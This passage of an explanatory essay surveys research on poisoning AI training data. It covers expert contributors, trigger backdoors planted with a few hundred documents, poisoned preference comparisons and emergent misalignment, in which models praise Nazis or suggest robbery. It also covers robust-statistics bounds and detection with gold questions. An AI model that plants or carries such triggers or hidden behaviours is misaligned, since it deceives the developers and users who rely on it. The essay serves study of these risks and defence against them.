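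Whether such a group is doing something wrong is a matter of opinion. A group that adds false labels to teach a model to respond to a dash is poisoning the data, as in the insurance example at the beginning, and the dash is the trigger. Hardt and colleagues describe their approach as "decidedly not adversarial", since the participants are pursuing legitimate interests that differ from the company's. They acknowledge that the technique is closely related to poisoning attacks, and the formula is the same whether a union or a gang of fraudsters uses it.

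A group can also try to make a classifier ignore a piece of information. Some examiners might think that the customer's district should not influence whether the insurer investigates a claim. They could label each claim with the most common decision among otherwise identical claims, whatever the district. This usually takes a much larger group. If knowing the district changes the label probabilities by one percentage point on average, the group needs about 17% of the data, according to the formula for this case, to guarantee that 90% of decisions don't depend on the district.

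### Joining, free-riding and getting in each other's way

Even a small group has to persuade people to join. Hardt and colleagues assume that each member gives up c to take part, and that outsiders get a share γ of the benefit S that members get. Joining is then worthwhile only if S − c > γS, which means S > c / (1 − γ).

If taking part costs 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, everyone has a reason to join once the group is large enough to achieve a benefit, S, of 0.4. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, S would have to exceed 2, which is impossible because it can't be higher than 1. The dash could easily have this problem, since any freelancer who heard about it could add it to a résumé later without having helped to train the model.

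The ultimatum-game experiments suggest that this calculation may be too pessimistic, because participants gave up money to train an AI that only others would face. But they gave up very little, and someone who risks losing a well-paid contract might be less generous.

The 2023 theory covers only one group, but several may try to influence the same model. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) simulated two groups acting at once, in text classification and in a recommender system. In some cases, a group that achieved almost 100% of its goal alone achieved only about 25% when the other group was active. The groups could also help each other without meaning to.

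Two groups can clash if they use the same symbol for different labels. If 100 freelancers use a dash to signal "web developer" and 60 others use it to signal "database administrator", a classifier that gives only one label will output "web developer" whenever the dash appears. The 60 might have succeeded with a different symbol, but they would have had to know about the other group.

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extended the theory to any number of groups and showed how their success depends on their sizes and how compatible their aims are. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) added limits on success that a group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and plans. This is more realistic for contractors who don't know who else is on the project.

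Developers can also make steering harder. Differential privacy, for instance, limits how much any one person's data can change the model, usually by adding random noise during training. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies collective action against models trained this way. The limit applies to each person separately, so it is weaker against larger groups. The noise also tends to hide rare patterns, which could include the exceptions the insurer was paying its examiner to teach.

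## What deliberate poisoning plants in a model

Someone who poisons data may want to make a model worse at everything, make it give false answers about one subject, or plant a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Ordinary tests catch general damage much more easily than they catch the other two. A freelancer who marks her résumé with a dash, by contrast, still wants the job platform's model to work, because she needs it to recommend her.

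Suppose the insurer tests its claims model on 1,000 files with known answers, and a model trained on unpoisoned data gets 95% right. If an examiner scrambled enough labels to lower the score to 80%, the insurer would notice at once. If she taught the model that the policy never covers storm damage to fences, and ten of the test files were about fences, the score would fall by at most one percentage point, which could easily be chance. If she planted a trigger, such as the name of a repair firm, and no test file mentioned that firm, the score wouldn't change.

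General damage is also hard for one person to cause. The contractor who told Cox about picking the worst outputs doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of raters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies such damage. Its experiments train language models on web text mixed with gibberish or French translations, then measure how well the models predict clean text. That measurement averages over many subjects, so a false belief about fences would barely affect it.

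### A false belief about one subject

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that developers use for pretraining. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) with medical misinformation and trained models on the result.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the experiment, reports that the poisoned models gave 4.8% more harmful answers to questions designed to elicit them. It doesn't make clear whether this is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If a clean model gave 20 harmful answers to 100 such questions, a poisoned one would give about 21 if the increase is relative, or about 25 if it is in percentage points. Scores on standard language tests stayed the same.

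One token in 100,000 can be enough because the model has little else to learn from on that point, as was the case with the few résumés that had an unusual dash. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that the names of specific medications are among the rarest medical terms in The Pile, while terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most common. If the collection has 2,000 honest documents about a drug, adding 500 false ones makes a fifth of the model's training documents about that drug false, however large the rest of the collection is.

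*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested a milder kind of false belief, in which planted public discussions favour one of two entities. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, preferred the favoured entity 55.3% of the time after training on clean data. This rose by 3 percentage points when planted text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and by 18.6 points when it made up 0.1%.

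Much of this shift disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Even these larger models are tiny by today's standards, but the trend is reassuring about false beliefs that come from the web.

Paid experts' data often enters at the fine-tuning stage, when less training remains to weaken the effect of any poison. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* poisoned the fine-tuning data. Harmful recommendations became more common as the poisoned share grew, while scores on medical benchmarks stayed about the same.

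### Triggers and the 250 documents

Researchers used to measure poison as a share of the training data. By that measure, larger models should be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would need to plant more poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

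Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise.

Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to guess as one picked at random from 50 equally likely options.

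The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so the effect was no weaker when the share was about 22 times smaller. A plausible reason is that larger models are trained on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but also learn more from each example. The leading commercial models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and nobody has published a similar test on them.

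The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which matters more for expert contributors. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. This formula fits their results, where S is the success rate, β is the number of poisoned examples and n is the total number of examples:

S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

The formula implies that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. If success depended on the share of poisoned examples, the larger set would need 3,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so the exact numbers mean little, but the raw results also show that the size of the set has little effect. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, learned to switch languages after a trigger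 more than 80% of the time, whether the set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Standard tests did not help detect the poisoning. A poisoned version of Pythia, a family of open research models, scored within one percentage point of the clean version on eight benchmarks. The Llama model's score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75% after training on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. But it fell further, to 50%, when all 1,000 examples were clean, so a lower score did not indicate poisoning.

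One later experiment needed even fewer examples, and another needed more. *PoisonForge* (2026) tests a planted bias towards an entity on one kind of task. The insurer's assistant might, for instance, mention a certain repair firm whenever it writes about water damage. Ten poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 1,000 produced the behaviour 38.8% of the time on average across 12 models. Eleven of the models exceeded 70% in at least one version of the experiment. On other tasks, the entity appeared in 0.47% of answers, and benchmark scores changed by no more than one point.

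*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) shows that the amount of clean data can matter. Its poisoned examples taught a model to answer in German when a particular name came up. With 100,000 clean examples, one model learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. In further runs with 500 poisoned examples, extra clean data weakened the effect once there was, on average, less than one poisoned example per training batch (the group of examples a model processes in one step). With 1,500 poisoned examples, the effect persisted even alongside 400,000 clean ones. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples with no clean data had no effect, so a higher share of poisoned data doesn't guarantee a stronger effect.

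### Poisoned preference comparisons

A contributor who only compares outputs has less control, because she can't write the answers that the model learns from. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an attack by an annotator whose job is to write prompts and choose the less harmful of two answers. Anthropic had collected a public dataset of comparisons this way. Rando and Tramèr altered part of it so that the harmful answer was marked as preferred whenever a trigger was present.

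Poisoning only 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present, below the 50% expected by chance. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed the same even with 10% of the data poisoned.

But the assistant trained with that reward model was much harder to corrupt. In this second stage, the attacker doesn't control the assistant's new answers or their scores. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 comparisons, before the assistant reliably gave harmful answers to triggered requests. Less poison was enough if the developer trained for longer or the attacker focused on one harmful topic.

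The result also depends on the developer using the same prompts in both stages. If the developer uses new prompts in the second stage, the trigger may never appear while the assistant learns from the reward model.

Later work confirms the threat but leaves its size unclear. Souly and colleagues cite PoisonBench, a 2024 set of tests that found such attacks feasible, including with a newer method that trains the assistant directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They add that earlier studies of this stage often report only the poisoned share and didn't examine how success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data. In a project with a million comparisons, an attacker might therefore need 50,000 if success depends on reaching the same 5% share, or only about 2,100 if it depends on reaching the same number. In a project with 1,000 equally productive contributors, 5% is the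 work of 50 people.

### Wrong answers in one field, bad behaviour in others

In all these experiments, the model learned roughly what the bad data showed. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model can learn something much broader. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws nobody had asked for. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

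Wrong advice can have the same effect as flawed code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using eight fields that included health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field, a language model wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The OpenAI team then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked every copy 44 unrelated questions.

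Training the model on wrong answers from any of the fields tested made it misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model was asked for ways to make money quickly and suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder for reviewers to spot.

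The wrong answers had to make up a large part of the data. In datasets of 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when about 25% of the health answers (1,500) or 75% of the code answers (4,500) were wrong. Wang and colleagues caution that these are not minimum figures. When only 5% of the data was bad, the models still passed the test, but activity inside them had begun to change.

Good data also weakened the effect in other experiments. When *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed bad advice with an equal amount of ordinary chat, only one of six models became noticeably misaligned, giving bad answers 18% of the time. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the same amount of bad data does more harm if it comes from four fields instead of one. If this result from a single independent researcher holds up, a few bad contributors in different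 professions could do more harm than the same number in one profession.

A model can become misaligned from scores as well as from written answers. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with an automatic grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the model became misaligned. So a contributor might not have to write anything harmful if she could consistently give harmful answers high scores. But she would see only a few of the model's answers, whereas the automatic grader scored all of them.

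### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that pretraining on millions of stories, arguments and jokes teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them cruel or dishonest. If a developer then trains it on bad advice, the model can fit this data by becoming more like a character who would give such advice. It can then also express that character's views on unrelated subjects, such as Nazis and bank robberies.

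Wang and colleagues looked for these characters with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into separate patterns called features. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice and found ten features that strongly affected misalignment. The most important, a "toxic persona" feature, was most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Several others were most active on sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model improved the answers.

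*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four open models to pretraining text and found recurring stories about villains and domination. When Nadaf blocked the relevant part of a model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random part of the same size changed nothing.

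The apparent intention behind an answer may also matter. In Betley and colleagues' original study, training on the same kind of insecure code didn't cause misalignment if the user had asked for it to use in teaching. This fits the persona explanation, since a helpful teacher would write such code too.

Some findings are less consistent with this account. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage is broad but varies between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the bad training partly predicts where the damage will appear. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in one open model, but found that the internal changes earlier studies had linked to it didn't consistently match the model's behaviour. They think superficial properties of the data explain more of the effect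 than researchers had assumed.

### How far corrective training helps

Wang and colleagues largely reversed emergent misalignment in the model trained on insecure code by training it again on secure code. Fewer than 150 examples reduced misalignment to about 0.1%. Even training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced it to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, though, some kinds of bad behaviour remained more common than before the insecure-code training.

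Rao and colleagues saw an even faster recovery when they trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model, and it resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, bad training could misalign the model again. This doesn't disprove Wang and colleagues' result, which came from a different model and different data, but a quick recovery in one experiment isn't strong evidence of a lasting cure.

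A corrected model can also pass the usual tests and still misbehave elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but up to 8.7% of its answers were misaligned on the three matching questions about the sea that they highlight. One of these was about being bored on a fishing trip, so the bad behaviour had spread beyond recipes.

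Mixing insecure code with helpful conversations gave a similar result. On standard questions, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When Dubiński and colleagues asked for answers in a format that resembled programming, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Some misalignment appeared with as little as 5% insecure code. Training the model on 10,000 good examples afterwards didn't fully remove the misalignment.

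In effect, these models had acquired triggers that nobody planted. Training on good data made them behave well in general, but they still associated bad behaviour with the setting in which they had learned it. If an examiner had supplied hundreds of bad answers about insurance claims, an insurer's finished assistant might pass a general safety test but still misbehave on claims, the work the insurer bought it for.

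Further training has removed deliberate triggers in some experiments but not in others. Souly and colleagues retrained their poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 100 examples of the opposite behaviour, which cut the trigger's success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, similar retraining brought it close to zero. But the researchers knew what they had planted, so they could choose examples to counter it. They also cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, in which planted behaviours survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models.

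### What one expert could do

None of these experiments used contractors on a real project. Souly and colleagues mention that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but say researchers have studied the practical side of this less than attacks through the public web. The table compares how much bad data the main experiments used and where it entered.

| Where the bad data enters | Experiment | Bad examples | Share of the data | What the model learned |
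|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text for pretraining | Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens in the largest models | Gibberish after a trigger |
| Web text for pretraining | Alber and colleagues | Given only as a share | 0.001% of tokens | Medical errors |
| Fine-tuning set | Souly and colleagues (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 50–90 | 0.05–9% | A change of language after a trigger |
| Small fine-tuning set | *PoisonForge* | 10 | 1% | A bias on one kind of task |
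| Preference comparisons | Rando and Tramèr | About 2,100 | 5% | Harmful answers after a trigger |
| Small fine-tuning set | Wang and colleagues (health advice) | About 1,500 | 25% | Malicious answers on many subjects |

Anyone who can publish on the web can try to get poisoned text into pretraining data, and no project manager checks the work. But the developer may filter the text out, and later training can weaken its effect. A contractor's answers enter training at a later stage, in a much smaller dataset, so she needs fewer of them. But the developer knows who she is and pays other people to review her work. The experiments by Souly and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr, and Wang and colleagues did not include this review, so every bad example went into training.

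An expert who writes three long answers a day could produce ten bad ones within a week and 90 in six weeks. The 1,500 wrong answers that caused broad misalignment would take her two years of full-time work. However, a specialised dataset might come from only four people, so one dishonest person could supply a quarter of it. An examiner who gave subtly wrong answers just to protect her job might cause emergent misalignment without understanding it or wanting to cause it.

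It isn't certain that answers written by a person would do this. Wang and colleagues used wrong answers written by a language model, and one model's errors may resemble each other more than a person's do. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on web documents written by people didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model generated from the same content did. The two kinds of text differed in format as well as authorship. Experts on data projects usually write questions and answers, so their work resembles the model-generated text in format but the web documents in authorship. The most relevant experiment still missing is one in which professionals write subtly wrong answers in their own field.

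Several of the planted behaviours are also too simple for us to learn much about expertise from them. Souly and colleagues, *Homeopathic Learning* and *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* all rely on gibberish and a change of language, which are convenient because a computer can easily detect them. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that more complex behaviours might need more data. Teaching a model to misjudge a flood exclusion only when the claimant has a good lawyer could take far more than 250 examples, or might not work at all.

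The medical misinformation in the study by Alber and colleagues and the biased advice in *PoisonForge* are closer to what a dishonest expert might supply. Some frauds are also simple. The examiner who wants the assistant to pay every claim that names a certain repair firm only has to teach it to connect one name with one label, which is hardly more complicated than teaching it to switch to German.

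## How much damage each kind can do in theory

The poisoning experiments used different models and measures, so they can't show whether withholding, distortion or poisoning does the most harm when each affects the same share of the data. Two branches of mathematics allow that comparison. Robust statistics studies how far corrupted data can push an estimate from the truth, and learning theory studies how well a program can learn a rule from examples, including when some are false. Both usually assume the worst case, in which the person corrupting the data knows everything about the task and the learning method.

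*Introduction to Robust Statistics*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes three models of corruption. In subtractive corruption, someone removes true data of her choosing, as the examiner does when she hides unusual claims. In additive corruption, she inserts false data and leaves the true data alone, for example by inventing files that name a certain repair firm. In replacement corruption, called general contamination in the chapter, she replaces true data with false data. Distortion fits this model, since a shaded answer replaces an honest one. Honest error is closest to random noise, where errors occur at random.

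### Corrupting a tenth of the data

Suppose the insurer uses 1,000 reports to estimate the typical repair bill for a flooded kitchen. The true bills follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of $10,000 and a standard deviation *s* of $2,000. The table shows how far someone can move the mean and the median by corrupting 10% of the reports.

| What happens to the reports | Shift in the mean | Shift in the median |
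|---|---|---|
| 10% contain random errors, as often too high as too low | None on average | None on average |
| Someone deletes the highest 10% | 0.195*s* ($390) | 0.126*s* ($250) |
| Someone adds false reports until they make up 10% of the total | No limit | Up to 0.140*s* ($280) |
| Someone replaces the highest 10% with very low false reports | No limit | 0.253*s* ($510) |

Deleting the highest tenth lowers the mean by about 0.195*s*, where 0.195 is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off (0.1755) divided by the share that remains (0.9). The contributor can't do much more than this because she can only remove bills that exist. A false bill can be any size, so false bills can move the mean by any amount. If 100 of the 1,000 reports give a bill of $110,000, the mean doubles to $20,000.

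The median depends only on the order of the reports. With 900 honest reports and 100 absurdly high ones, the median is about the 500th-lowest honest report, or the 56th percentile of the true bills.

Distortion usually does less damage than the table allows, because the contributor wants her answers to look believable. If she raised 10% of the reports by two spreads ($4,000) each, the mean would rise by 0.2*s*, about as much as it falls when someone deletes the highest tenth.

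Random errors only make the mean less precise. If the errors in those 100 reports had the same spread as the bills, the margin of error would grow from about $124 to $130, and the insurer could offset this by collecting more reports.

Collecting more reports doesn't solve the problem if someone keeps corrupting the same share of them. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* proves this by comparing two cases. Suppose the true mean bill is $10,000 in the first and $10,560 in the second. Someone who supplies 10% of the data can add high bills in the first case and low bills in the second so that the final datasets look exactly the same. No method can then distinguish the two cases, so in one of them its estimate must be off by at least half the gap, or $280.

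This is also the most that the median can be off when someone adds 10% false reports. The same argument gives the median's figures for deletion and replacement, so no method can promise a smaller worst-case error than the median when bills follow a bell curve. An insurer that uses the median faces roughly similar risks from hidden bills and added false ones, while one that uses the mean faces a far greater risk from false bills than from hidden ones.

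The comparison changes if the data includes rare extremes. In a set of 999 claims of $10,000 and one $5 million claim for a factory fire, the mean is $14,990, and deleting the fire claim lowers it by a third. The median is $10,000 even if nobody hides the fire, so it doesn't reflect the loss, just as it didn't reflect the rot that only one examiner noticed. Other robust methods can have the same drawback.

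### When each file contains many numbers

Real data is harder to protect because each item has many features. Suppose the insurer records 400 unrelated measurements for every claim, and a saboteur supplies 10% of the files. In each of her files, every measurement is one spread above the honest average. No single value looks odd, because about one honest value in six is at least that high. Her files also lie 20 spreads (the square root of 400) from the centre overall, about as far as a typical honest file.

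But her files all lie in the same direction, so they shift the mean by 0.1 spreads on each measurement and two spreads overall. Taking the median of each measurement separately is even worse, with a shift of 0.14 spreads on each and 2.8 overall. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that nobody can identify the false points in such data one by one, even when together they move the mean a long way.

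For decades, the methods that did better than this took far too long to run on data with many features. In their lecture notes *Robust Statistics*, Bahng and Zhang (2026) call the last decade a breakthrough because provably reliable and efficient methods now exist for several such problems. In the example, a program could look for a direction along which the files vary more than normal. The variance along the saboteur's direction would be about 37 times the normal amount.

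### Learning a rule from wrong labels

Random errors do surprisingly little harm when a model is learning a rule for choosing between two labels, such as an insurer's "pay" and "deny." In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) studied labels that are each wrong with the same probability η, independently of one another and of the example's content. They proved that a program can still learn the right rule at any η below one half, given enough examples. At exactly one half, the labels are coin flips and contain no information.

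Their proof compares how often each candidate rule disagrees with the labels. The right rule disagrees only when a label is wrong, at a rate of η. A rule that gets a share *d* of cases wrong disagrees either when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong:

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

This is always more than η, so the right rule has the fewest disagreements in the long run. As η approaches one half, the gap shrinks and the program needs more examples to be sure of it. For a list of N candidate rules, a target error ε and a chance δ of failure, it is enough to have

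m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples. The table assumes 1,000 candidate rules, a target error of 5% and a 5% chance of failure.

| Labels that are wrong at random | Gap between the right rule and one with 5% error | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 percentage points | 24,000 |
| 40% | 1 percentage point | 212,000 |
| 45% | 0.5 percentage points | 848,000 |

If no labels are wrong, a simpler argument shows that about 200 examples are enough, so a learner can overcome random errors but needs many more examples to do it. Few experts make mistakes at random, though. An examiner who misreads the flood exclusion, for example, gets every excluded flood claim wrong and most other claims right.

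A saboteur can place her errors where they do the most harm. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, assume that each example has a fixed chance of being an error, and that an adversary decides what the error looks like. They proved that, for almost any set of rules worth learning, the share of errors must stay below

ε / (1 + ε).

For a target error of 5%, this is about 4.8%. It doesn't matter how much data the program has or how long it runs.

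The proof again uses two imagined worlds. In one, the policy covers frost damage but not fences, and in the other it's the reverse. The insurer's stack of files marked "pay" has 100 honest files, including five of whichever kind the policy covers. The saboteur adds five files of the other kind.

| Files marked "pay" | World 1: frost covered | World 2: fences covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | 95 honest | 95 honest |
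| Frost claims | 5 honest | 5 false |
| Fence claims | 5 false | 5 honest |

Both stacks contain the same 105 files. If the saboteur also makes the files marked "deny" match, the program can only guess which world it is in. If it guesses wrong, it will deny 5% of the claims it should pay. The saboteur needed only 5 of the 105 files, or 4.8%, to cause this.

The two theorems involve the same threshold. Random noise makes learning impossible when half the labels are wrong, and half the labels are wrong among both the frost claims and the fence claims. A person who makes random errors has to spoil half of all the labels to prevent learning, while the saboteur only has to match the honest evidence on one rare kind of claim. The specialists who reversed most of the comparisons about flood exclusions had the same advantage as the saboteur.

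Below the limit, learning is possible in principle. Kearns and Li show that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples works if the share of malicious errors is less than a quarter of the target error, which is 1.25% for a target of 5%. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, the number of examples this approach needs can grow with the inverse square of the distance to the limit, so halving that distance would require about four times as many.

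A contributor may also be able to choose which examples to corrupt. Kearns and Li's main model corresponds to a saboteur who is given a random selection of claims to label. Someone with access to the whole archive could instead find the most informative files and replace them. Theorists call this nasty noise. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that this freedom makes almost no difference if the learning method has to work for every possible mix of cases, but can make an arbitrarily large difference if the mix is fixed and computing time is limited. The proof of the second result relies on artificial problems built from cryptographic functions, and nothing suggests that insurance claims resemble them.

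### How withholding makes errors worse

Kearns and Li also studied programs that see only one kind of example. An insurer might collect only approved claims because it wants the model to imitate good decisions. In that case, even random errors have to stay below ε/(1 + ε), instead of one half.

Suppose the insurer covers everything except fences. Any denied claim that someone accidentally files under "pay" will then be a fence claim. After a few such mistakes, the "pay" stack looks just as it did in the saboteur's example, and the program can't determine whether fences are covered. The "deny" stack would show that they aren't, because it consists almost entirely of fence claims.

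The limit for malicious errors can drop much further when the system learns only from successful cases. For rules that list conditions a claim must meet, such as "the policy is current and the customer reported the damage on time", the limit is below ε/(n − 1), where ε is the target error and *n* is the number of yes-or-no facts the rule might use. With 20 such facts and a target error of 5%, the limit is below about 0.26%. An expert who supplies only successful cases could therefore make her colleagues' mistakes much more harmful, even if everything she supplies is correct.

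### Why missing evidence is different

If four flood specialists label ten files each and one of them falsifies hers, the correct labels outnumber the false ones by 30 to 10. A program that follows the majority gets the right answer, and the insurer can delete the false files if it finds them. If all four withhold their files, the program has no flood labels to count, and reweighting, filtering or voting on the other claims can't reveal what the policy says about floods.

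Falsifying data can still do more damage than withholding it. If all four specialists falsify their flood files, the model learns the wrong rule with confidence, whereas a model trained without any flood files might guess correctly. False data is easier to repair than missing data only while honest evidence about the same cases remains, and someone who replaces honest answers with false ones can remove that evidence.

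Statisticians have a similar result for numbers. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) notes that when nothing restricts why values are missing, there is generally no method whose error shrinks to zero as the data grows. To do better, the insurer has to know something about the data or how it went missing.

*Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2024) shows how much such knowledge can help. Suppose the bills follow a bell curve with a known spread, and the examiner hides high bills more often than low ones, but every bill has some minimum chance of appearing. Her selection then distorts the curve only to a limited degree, while a different true mean would change its far ends much more. With enough data, the insurer can therefore work out the mean even if most of the bills are subject to her selection.

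False values can cause unlimited error once they are as common as the honest values the insurer can see. If no honest values are missing, this happens when half the data is false. If half of the honest values are missing, it happens when false values make up a third of all records, including the missing ones.

But recovering selectively hidden values takes a very large number of records. In the formula that Ma and colleagues derive, the part of the squared error caused by selection shrinks with the logarithm of the number of records. An insurer with 1,000 usable records would need about a million to halve that part of the error. The method also requires the examiner to let some bills of every size through, so it doesn't work if she hides every large bill. And the theory assumes that each missing value appears as a blank in the records, but a claim that the examiner never handed over leaves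 no blank.

### What changes with large neural networks

The impossibility results apply to any learning method, including a large neural network. If two worlds produce exactly the same training data, no network can use that data to tell them apart. A language model may still guess correctly that this policy covers frost, because its pretraining data included text about many insurance policies. That works for ordinary policy terms, but not for a local fraud that only the examiner knows about.

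Guarantees that a program can tolerate errors are much less useful for such networks. Angluin and Laird's formula depends on the number of candidate rules. A network with 13 billion weights, the largest size in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, can represent up to 2^208,000,000,000 rules if it stores each weight in 16 bits. With 20% of the labels wrong and a target error of 5%, the formula requires about 320 trillion labelled examples. Nobody has that many, so the theorem can't explain why networks often learn well from imperfect labels, or guarantee that they will.

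The classification theorems are about average error on the kind of cases that the program normally sees, and a rare trigger hardly affects that average. So the near-constant number of poisoned documents that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments doesn't contradict Kearns and Li's theorem.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can plant a trigger in linear models and in a common type of neural network, if the attacker makes the planted pattern strong enough. These systems are much simpler than a chat assistant, so the proof is little help in estimating how many bad answers an expert would need to write.

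The theorems also assume that the model will face the same kind of cases it trained on. They therefore don't cover harm that spreads to other subjects, such as when a model trained on bad car advice recommends robbing a bank.

*Homeopathic Learning* found that adding clean examples can make the poison work better. This is the clearest departure from the theory, in which the worst-case limit on damage always tightens as the share of false examples falls. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 pictures of 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also contained correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the researchers put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier called them 7 9.8% of the time. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch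 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

The clean pictures meant that the classifier could fit the false labels only by using the patch. Otherwise, it could have used the shapes of the digits 0 to 4, the patch or both.

*Homeopathic Learning* describes this with a simple regression model. Suppose a planted behaviour can depend on the task, with weight *a*, and on the trigger, with weight *b*, and the task is three times as prominent in each example. Fitting the poisoned examples requires 3*a* + *b* = 1. Training often penalises large weights, which favours the smallest pair that fits, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. The trigger alone produces only a tenth of the behaviour. Adding clean examples of the same task, which don't show the behaviour, forces *a* to zero and *b* to 1, so the trigger alone produces all of it.

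The same thing happened with language models. Qwen3-8B, an open model, learned from outdated bird names that appeared only in requests from a user called Michael. When Michael later asked about other things, 8.1% of its answers sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding current bird names in requests from other users raised that share to 71.9%.

The clean examples strengthened the planted behaviour most when they closely resembled the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger. Unrelated instructions weakened it. An insurer that tries to dilute a suspect examiner's files with honest ones about the same kind of claim could therefore be supplying the contrast that makes her trigger work.

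## Detecting bad contributors by comparing their answers

If an insurer suspects one examiner, it can delete her files instead of trying to dilute them. To decide whom to suspect, it can compare each examiner's answers with ones it already knows to be right, or with colleagues' answers to the same files. Both methods judge a person's whole record, whereas other checks look for single corrupted examples.

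### Questions with known answers

A gold question is a task with a known answer, mixed in with other tasks to check a contributor. Gold questions work well against people who don't read the task. If there are two possible labels, someone who clicks at random has about one chance in a million of getting all 20 gold questions right.

Gold questions work much less well against someone who is honest most of the time. Suppose an examiner falsifies 5% of her answers, chosen at random. The chance that she answers 20 gold questions without falsifying any is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The insurer would need 59 gold questions to have a 95% chance of getting at least one false answer from her.

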